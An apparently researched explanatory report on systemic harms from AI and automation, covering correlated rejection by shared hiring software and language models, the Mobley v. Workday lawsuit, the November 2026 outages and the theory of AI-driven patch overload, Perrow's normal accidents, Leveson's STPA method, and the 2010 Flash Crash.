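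Whether chatbots do good on average depends on whom they replace. Suppose that therapy helps twice as much as a chatbot. Someone with no other care then gains one unit of benefit from using the chatbot, while someone who gives up therapy for it loses one. The chatbot does good on average only if fewer than half its users would otherwise have seen a therapist. That is probably the case, since few people have a therapist, but friends and relatives also provide care, and far more people have them. For someone like Adam Raine, whose parents say that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his family, the alternative may have been a conversation at home.

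## Hiring software shared by many employers

Employers turn down most applicants, and hardly anyone would call one rejection an incident. But serious harm can result if every employer turns down the same people, which becomes more likely when they all buy their screening software from a few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used algorithms from a single supplier, HireVue.

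Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use the same software with the same settings, all ten reject the same half of applicants.

| | Ten independent judgements | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants each employer rejects | 50% | 50% |
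| Average rejections per applicant | 5 | 5 |
| Applicants rejected by all ten | about 0.1% | 50% |
| Applicants accepted by all ten | about 0.1% | 50% |

Comparing average outcomes would show no difference between the two columns, and neither would auditing any one employer. The arithmetic is the same as for a fleet of cars that all fail together, except that here the linked failures fall on one person. Someone has to follow the same applicants from employer to employer to see the pattern, and no single employer has the records to do that.

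### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can hurt employers too, even without an unexpected failure.

In their basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept whatever offer they get. Each firm can rank candidates with its own recruiter or with software that its rival can also use. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The software is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms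 the same ranking.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's error models, a ranking is less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the software, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the software 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

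| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the software | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then get 61.9 each on average, compared with 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters. The first firm to hire does better with the software (73.9 against 71.4), but the second does worse (50.0 against 52.7) because it has to take the software's next choice and gets no second opinion. When both firms use the software, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when two less accurate recruiters judge separately.

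Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some slightly more accurate software will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the candidate a ranking puts first must be worth more on average than the one it puts second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Some common models of error violate the first condition, and in one of them sharing the software makes no difference.

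The losses are usually small. In the example above, the loss is 0.2%, and it occurs only if the software puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the software is more accurate than that, both firms gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and one of about 0.2% with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The model is a good reason not to assume that a tool that helps each firm must help them all together, but it is not evidence that companies are hiring worse people today.

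### Repeated rejection in real applications

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the effect on applicants by dividing the share rejected everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. The ratio is ½ ÷ (½)¹⁰ = 512 for the ten employers with shared software and 1 for independent employers. In laboratory tests on three standard datasets, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Building systems on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

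The 2026 study applied the same idea to real job seekers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of other people. The model then determined whether each applicant was recommended. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

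Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If these rejections had been independent, the figures would have been roughly 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). These are approximations because rejection rates vary between positions, but the study's own baseline, which accounts for that variation, was also well below the observed rates.

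Some of the gap would exist even if employers didn't share a supplier, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose ten employers judge independently, and applicants' chances of acceptance are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each employer would reject half the applicants, and 1 in 11 applicants would be rejected by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

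They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. The comparison is weak because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Recruiters might agree much more about real people.

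The way pymetrics worked provides better evidence for a shared cause. It kept an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against the applicant at every client during that time.

The extreme case of the ten employers did not occur. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. Because people don't apply to 495 kinds of job, the researchers also limited each person to models that plausibly similar applicants had faced. People then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

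Averages can hide harm in a second way in the same data. American regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When each position was tested separately, about 11% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the city's official example appears to pool data from all of a supplier's clients, which would hide these failures.

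### Language models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers may help less than employers expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

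Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms' decisions had been independent, and 75% if every firm had used the same model. The simulated firms probably agreed more than real employers would, because they all advertised the same job. Some of the résumés were also a poor fit for that job.

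To find the source of the agreement, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested two versions of ten open models, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to call back. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. The further training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%.

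That rise is not necessarily bad. Ten models choosing at random between two candidates would exclude about 1% of applicants (11 ÷ 1,024), but ten perfect judges would exclude half, because they would all reject the weaker candidate in each pair. Most of the new agreement seemed to come from the models giving more weight to skills and experience.

The results on age are more troubling. The researchers gave otherwise identical applicants different names and graduation dates, and the trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Further training had made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants. Human employers discriminate too, but unevenly. In the experiment with fictitious applications, about a fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the racial bias. When only some employers are prejudiced, an older applicant can find work with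 the others, but this becomes much harder if nearly every model on the market has the same bias.

### When exclusion becomes a wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman give the best-known argument that such a pattern can wrong people even if no single decision does. They start with a manager who will interview only people in purple shoelaces. They think this arbitrary rule wrongs nobody, because the manager has no duty to applicants to pursue the firm's interests efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race wrongs them because it is discriminatory, not because it is arbitrary.) But if one supplier's software applied the shoelace rule across a whole industry, people without purple shoelaces would lose access to a line of work. They argue that a harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that predicts good work has at least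 some justification, though Creel and Hellman think exclusion on this scale may be troubling even then.

They argue that software could meet every standard test of fairness between groups and still wrong the individuals it keeps misjudging. In later work, Creel adds that people shut out this way could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture need not exclude more people. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 model, but here he and the philosopher Brian Hedden mostly defend shared systems. Their main point is that employers have jobs to fill. If 100 people apply to ten employers with five jobs each, 50 will be hired whether the employers use one ranking or ten, because an employer that loses its first choice moves down the list. With three candidates, two firms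 hiring one person each, and random rankings, a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones, a third of the time in both cases.

This is a good correction to the ten-employer example, which counts acceptances rather than jobs. It does not fully answer Creel and Hellman, though, because they also object to who gets left out and for how long. If the same 50 people lose every round, they are worse off than if the losses rotate. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent software will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that a varied set of algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Both points are true in principle, but pymetrics reused the same game results for long enough to cover many people's entire job search.

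In Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's model of a matching market, which Hedden and Raghavan describe, many firms make offers at once, and applicants choose among the offers they get. Employers do better with separate algorithms, because the chance that they hire only the best candidates approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. This result depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common enough, firms with separate algorithms hire almost at random. Successful applicants, however, do better under monoculture, because anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job they like most.

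Monoculture also reduces the advantage of sending out many applications, which is easier for people with more time and money. Kim and colleagues tested this prediction with language models. When every firm used the same model, people who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as people who applied to one. When the firms chose at random, people who applied to 30 were about seven times as likely.

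Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one shared system is easier to audit and correct than dozens of separate ones, because its ranking leads directly to hiring decisions. This is persuasive only if someone outside the company can examine the system. Outsiders rarely have that access. The pymetrics data were an exception, but even there the supplier's earlier analysis, which pooled all positions, had found no differences that would prompt scrutiny.

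Human recruiters' decisions are also correlated, because recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Replacing them with shared software may therefore add less correlation than the ten-employer example suggests. Nobody knows how much less, because no study has followed a large number of real applicants through many employers with human screeners.

### Randomising or varying the software

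Creel's preferred remedy is for each employer to add some randomness to its screening. In the ten-employer example, suppose each employer gives a tenth of its interviews to randomly chosen applicants whom the shared software rejected. Each rejected applicant then has a 10% chance of an interview at each employer, and the share of applicants who get no interviews falls from 50% to about 17% (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰).

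Randomising lowers the share of suitable interviewees more when the software is better at judging candidates. If 60% of the people it accepts and 40% of those it rejects are suitable, the share drops from 60% to 58%. If the figures are 95% and 5%, it drops from 95% to 86%. The drop is therefore smallest where the software's judgements are closest to arbitrary, which is also where Creel and Hellman think exclusion is hardest to justify.

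A more targeted version would favour applicants whose estimated quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that if a shared system always picks the safest-looking people, no one finds out whom it has underrated. They cite a test on data from a Fortune 500 company, in which an algorithm that raised the scores of candidates with uncertain estimates chose a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

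Employers could instead use different models, but choosing models for variety can mean giving up accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies train models on their own data instead of the same public datasets, but this would be expensive for a small employer.

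Hedden and Raghavan propose pooling many algorithms into one shared score. In their simulations, this produced better hires than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. It would not help anyone whom the pooled score underrates, and somebody would have to pay to collect all the information that separate employers now gather.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a supplier can be liable for a pattern across its customers. Derek Mobley, who sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023, claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

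A hundred rejections prove little by themselves. Someone with a 2% chance at each job would have about a 13% chance of being rejected from all hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰). A suit against a single employer would have covered only that employer's decisions. By suing the supplier, Mobley can treat all his rejections as results of one product and combine his evidence with that of people who applied elsewhere.

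In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed others to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

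On November 10, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. It also denies, in effect, that its customers form a monoculture, arguing that the three features at issue came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only as each customer switches them on and configures them.

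Whether it is right depends on how similar the results were across employers, which the software's records could help show. Separate configuration does not rule out similar results, because pymetrics also built a model for each client, and those models still rejected the same people more often than chance would predict.

Even if Mobley wins, his case would address only part of Creel and Hellman's concern. Discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race, age and disability. An applicant whom every employer's software rejects for an arbitrary reason unrelated to those characteristics would have no claim under it.

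Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing is due on March 9, 2027. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group bringing age claims, its members would have to sue individually, each with far less evidence of a pattern.

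## The outages of November 2026 and accidents without a failed part

Over five days in November 2026, separate faults disrupted Microsoft's email service, the American air traffic control network, a system that United Airlines pilots need before take-off, and payments at JPMorgan Chase. Nobody has shown that AI helped cause any of them, but according to anonymous sources, bankers and intelligence officials gave Congress an explanation in which AI did its job correctly and still contributed to the damage. Even if that explanation is wrong, it describes a kind of harm that would not show up in an AI's incident record or error rate.

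### What failed

The Microsoft outage began at 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on November 12 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Software that Microsoft first deployed in July contained a hidden defect, which became a problem when the chat service Teams switched its traffic to a gateway that also handled email. A separate fault had already put nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of use. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were not responding. Most users could not open their mailboxes, and parts of other services that depend on the email system also suffered, according to Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries.

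At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday, November 13, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs high-altitude flights. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such stop since September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the network. It became stable again once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked two sites, in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas.

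On Monday, November 16, United's pilots lost access to the data they use to calculate take-off performance, which delayed hundreds of flights, according to IBTimes UK's *United Airlines Outage Disrupts Departing Flights Just Days After FAA Failure* (2026). The same day, faults at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and payments for hours. Some customers of Wells Fargo, US Bank or Bank of America said that their payments to or from Chase were slow too, according to Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026).

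### Was AI involved?

That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI might be responsible. He was repeating a theory from a technology contact, whom he would not name, that programs able to write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the outages "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack. The contact's theory is very weak evidence, because it is an anonymous opinion about systems that other people run. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave an explanation that did not involve AI, and Microsoft ruled out AI agents. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. He may be right, but a lack of candor would not show that AI caused the outages.

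The *Washington Sun* then reported a more specific explanation, that banks and government agencies were overloading old systems by rushing to install patches (updates that correct faults) for the many software weaknesses AI models were exposing. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, treats this as an admission by the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) attributes the explanation to three anonymous sources and rates it misleading because the official explanations contradict it. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that some patches for flaws found by AI have caused system failures, but how many of the November outages they caused, if any, remains unproven.

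| Outage | Public explanation | Could a rushed security patch have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July defect, switched traffic and missing capacity | Unlikely, since the defect was four months old |
| FAA | New router, installed during a change from copper wire to fibre | No, on every official account |
| United | Cause unclear | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | Possibly, if the release was a patch |
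| NSA internal systems | Planned maintenance | Possibly, if the maintenance included patching |

The timing is not strong evidence of a shared cause either. If outages of this size happen independently 20 times a year, one of them will be followed by at least three more within five days about once every 18 years. If they happen 40 times a year, such a cluster will occur about once every 16 months. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a major outage, and a nationwide ground stop probably made journalists more likely to report smaller ones. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had no evidence of a link, according to EconoTimes.

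Later findings have made the patching account even less likely for the FAA. On November 30, L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and a recent switch from copper to fibre had worsened the problem. The next day, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, blamed a bad installation. According to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026), technicians had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router in October. On November 13, a technician forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line. On December 2, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router. The router's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

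All these accounts describe a new router and a flood of messages, and none mentions AI or a security patch. They differ over who was at fault, and the official investigation is unfinished.

### If the patching account is right

Suppose the account is nevertheless true of one bank. An AI model correctly identifies flaws in the bank's software, and engineers write patches that each pass their own tests. The bank usually installs 20 patches a month but now installs 200. The number of pairs of patches that could clash rises from 190 to 19,900 (n(n − 1) ÷ 2 for n patches). If each pair has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an outage, the monthly risk rises from 0.2% to 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how ten times as many patches can bring almost a hundred times the risk, even if every patch is sound by itself.

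The AI's error rate would not reveal this, because every flaw it reported was real. A more accurate model might find more flaws and so lead to more patches. Incident reports on the AI would not help either, because the model worked as intended and its makers would have no failure to report at any reporting threshold. An investigation of the outage could find the connection, but only if someone asked why so many patches were due in the same month.

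Leaving the flaws unpatched might have been worse. Tangermann notes that Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in existing software, and attackers can use similar models to look for the same flaws. Suppose an outage would cost the bank $10 million, and delaying all the urgent patches for a month would leave a 1% chance of a break-in costing $500 million.

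| Choice | Expected cost of outages | Expected cost of break-ins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install all 200 now | $1.8 million | about $0 | $1.8 million |
| Delay them all | about $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Install the 50 most urgent now | $0.12 million | $0.5 million | about $0.6 million |

The last row assumes that the 50 most urgent patches remove 90% of the danger, and it leaves out the cost of installing the others later. On these numbers, rushing is much better than waiting, and setting priorities is better still. Customers would see the outages, though, and would never hear about the break-ins that the patches prevented. Someone who blamed the AI for the outages and stopped using it to find flaws would be choosing an option close to the most expensive row.

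### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote the classic study of accidents like these, *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

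A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff usually have weeks to sort out a strange interaction between departments. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

The FAA's network fits this description well. The new routers translate between its older and newer sections, and installing one at a remote radio site disrupted centres across the country. Bedford told Congress that this surprised him, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). More than 200 connection attempts arrived every second, so technicians had no time to study the fault before it spread. The ground stop loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft on the ground while technicians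 looked for the fault.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and so new ways for a system to go wrong. Backup arrangements were involved in at least three of that week's failures. Microsoft's trouble began when Teams switched to another gateway, and the FAA's flood spread over a backup copper line. Workday, the hiring-software company, said a problem in its disaster-recovery system had left customers' live data inconsistent, according to EconoTimes. If a main line and its backup each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they should coincide once in a million hours. But if just 1% of the main line's failures also disable the backup, both will be down about ten times as often.

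The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out a serious weakness of the theory in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so people are tempted to find both in any system that has just had an accident. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" also cite air traffic control as a complex, fast-moving system that people run with very few accidents. L3Harris says it has upgraded thousands of FAA sites without disrupting air traffic. Perrow's theory is more useful for deciding where to add slack than for predicting when an accident will happen.

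### Leveson's account of safety as control

Perrow's accidents typically start with several small failures that combine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emphasises that an accident may need no failure. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was most likely lost in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software followed its written requirements, but these left out the need to ignore such a signal, even though engineers knew that the sensors could produce one.

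Leveson developed a general model of such accidents, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because one controller's process model is wrong.

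This is useful in the dispute over the router because all the explanations could be true at once. The router may have worked as configured, the configuration may have been wrong for a faulty line, and the two types of router may have been incompatible only in those conditions. Anyone looking for a single root cause has to choose between these explanations, and each party has an obvious interest in the choice. An investigator using STAMP would instead ask why nothing stopped the combination from spreading to 17 centres.

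### Analysing the ground stop step by step

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, explains its four steps.

Analysts begin by listing the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. For air traffic control, these include deaths in a collision and passengers stranded by cancelled flights. Analysts then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions, which is narrower than the term's meaning in incident databases. One hazard here is that aircraft are flying while controllers lack reliable radar or radio. Another is that the network cannot carry the data needed to keep flights moving. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "a fault at one site must not disrupt control centres elsewhere".

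The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom. A simple version for the FAA's network is:

Transportation Department → FAA → L3Harris → technician → router → network

Commands travel to the right, and feedback should travel back to the left. A fuller diagram would include the air traffic controllers and pilots who depend on the network, and the companies that supply its equipment.

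In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. They ask how each command could create a hazard if someone failed to give it, gave it in the wrong conditions, at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ended it too soon or too late. The table applies this step to the FAA and to a company patching flaws found by AI.

| What goes wrong with the command | Air traffic network | Patching flaws found by AI |
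|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | L3Harris does not cut off a router that is flooding the network | The company leaves open a flaw that attackers can use |
| Wrong conditions | A technician connects a router while the fibre line is faulty | The company installs a patch that clashes with an old system |
| Wrong time or order | The FAA orders a ground stop long after radar has become unreliable | The company installs patches before testing them together |
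| Ends too soon or too late | The FAA lifts the ground stop before the network is stable | The company keeps up an emergency pace after closing the worst flaws |

Bedford says the technician did connect the router in the wrong conditions, and Duffy has said that L3Harris was too slow to find and contain the problem. The two entries about the ground stop are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the FAA made either mistake. The right-hand column shows that STPA does not automatically favour caution, because failing to patch can be as unsafe as patching badly.

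Finally, analysts ask why someone would take each unsafe action. The technician was an Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), so carelessness is not the obvious explanation. His process model was wrong because he did not know about the fault in the fibre line. Duffy also said that technicians at the site lacked adequate equipment to monitor the network. One useful safeguard would be a test that prevents installation on a faulty line. Another would be a limit on each device's connection attempts, which would contain a flood whatever caused it.

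A record of past installations would have given little warning. Officials said the same devices had been installed at least 68 times without problems. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 4%, and it is even weaker evidence about installations on a faulty line. The failed attempt in October was more informative, but it harmed nobody, so it was easy to treat as an ordinary delay.

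After the stop, the FAA reconfigured more than 60 other routers to switch off the function that had caused the flooding, and it stopped installing new ones. "This particular incident will not happen again," Duffy told senators. He is probably right, but a different device could break the same constraint in a different way. He also admitted that the FAA's oversight of its contractors was "not to the level we should have" (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Yet the investigation his department then requested concerns L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. An analyst using STPA would examine the FAA and the department as closely as L3Harris.

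### System safety applied to AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, brought these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He draws seven lessons from Leveson's work, and his central claim is that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Analysts also have to examine where people use it, whom it affects, and which formal and informal rules govern its use. In the patching example, the AI gives a security team feedback about flaws, and the team decides which patches to install. The feedback is accurate, but it arrives faster than the team and its old computers can safely act on it. The remedy is to change how the team prioritizes and tests patches, which improving the model would not do.

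Others have tried the method on particular systems. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and an older technique to text-to-image software. It found social and ethical hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams, even with little information about the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published safety argument about controlling a possibly untrustworthy AI agent. It found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss.

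These studies show that STPA can identify plausible hazards for AI systems, but not that it prevents harm. Industry may also be reluctant to use it. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, who thought the approach could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning companies. STPA is also harder to apply to a large neural network than to a conventional controller, because the network has no list of rules for an engineer to read, and analysts may have to guess when it will issue an unsafe command.

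### The Flash Crash

The best-documented example of harm from interacting programs is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within the hour. Staff of the two main American market regulators described their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.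 This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

A simplified model shows how such a loop can run away. Let B be the ordinary volume per minute, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m trades in total as other firms pass it on. Then

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × m × volume last minute

Volume settles at about 1.8 times its ordinary level if m is 5, and at 10 times its ordinary level if m is 10. Once m exceeds about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), volume grows every minute without limit. Testing the selling program alone would never reveal this threshold, because m depends on how other firms' programs respond.

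A futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. In June 2010, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any large stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this pause with limits on how far a stock's price can move. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Like the ground stop, these circuit breakers add slack to a tightly coupled system.

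Circuit breakers also work without a correct diagnosis of what started the fall. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the same futures market, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The official investigation had not identified him, and how much he contributed is still disputed.

The new safeguards created new interactions, which is consistent with Perrow's theory. On August 24, 2015, they paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders struggled to price funds while some of the stocks in them were not trading, and this probably made the disorder worse.

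### Probabilities, boundaries and hindsight

Leveson deliberately leaves probabilities out of STPA because nobody has reliable frequencies for design errors or unfamiliar interactions, and a made-up number can hide a serious hazard. This is a fair reason not to use probabilities to decide which hazards to look for. But an organisation that has found 300 unsafe control actions and has money to fix 30 must choose between them. It can rank them by the severity of the loss and the cost of the remedy, though rough probabilities would often improve the ranking. STPA is also not enough to decide whether the bank in the earlier example should install its patches now or later, because that depends on how likely outages and break-ins are. STPA and outcome comparison work better together, because STPA can be used to find the ways in which patches could do harm, and an outcome comparison to weigh that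 harm against the harm of delay.

The boundary of the system is also partly a matter of choice. An analysis of the ground stop could end at the router, or it could extend to the FAA's contracts, Congress's budget and the market for copper wire. The *STPA Handbook* advises drawing the boundary around what the designers can control. This is practical, but it makes the result depend on who pays for the analysis. L3Harris cannot control how the FAA supervises it, so its own analysts could reasonably leave that supervision out. An independent investigator with authority over all the parties can draw a wider boundary. It makes sense to stop widening it once that reveals no more constraints that anyone could enforce. Outcome comparison also requires someone to choose which losses to count, but that choice is easier to overlook when the result is a single number.

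The hindsight objection is most damaging to Perrow, whose categories can fit almost any accident after it has happened. STPA is less vulnerable because analysts can use it beforehand and commit to a list of what could go wrong. Koopman and Widen, who reason in a similar way, warned about mass strandings of robotaxis before the San Francisco blackout. Leveson reports a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute in which analysts applied several methods to the design of a real nuclear plant. The analysts did not know that the plant had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found how it could happen.

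One success reported by the method's inventor is weak evidence, and a long enough list of hazards will include some that come true. A better test would have separate teams use different methods on the same systems, publish their lists of hazards, and then count each team's false alarms and the later accidents it predicted. Hanson reports that L3Harris has finished just over 70% of the FAA's planned move from copper to fibre, so the remaining sites would be a good place to run this test.

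## Systemic-risk assessment under European Union law

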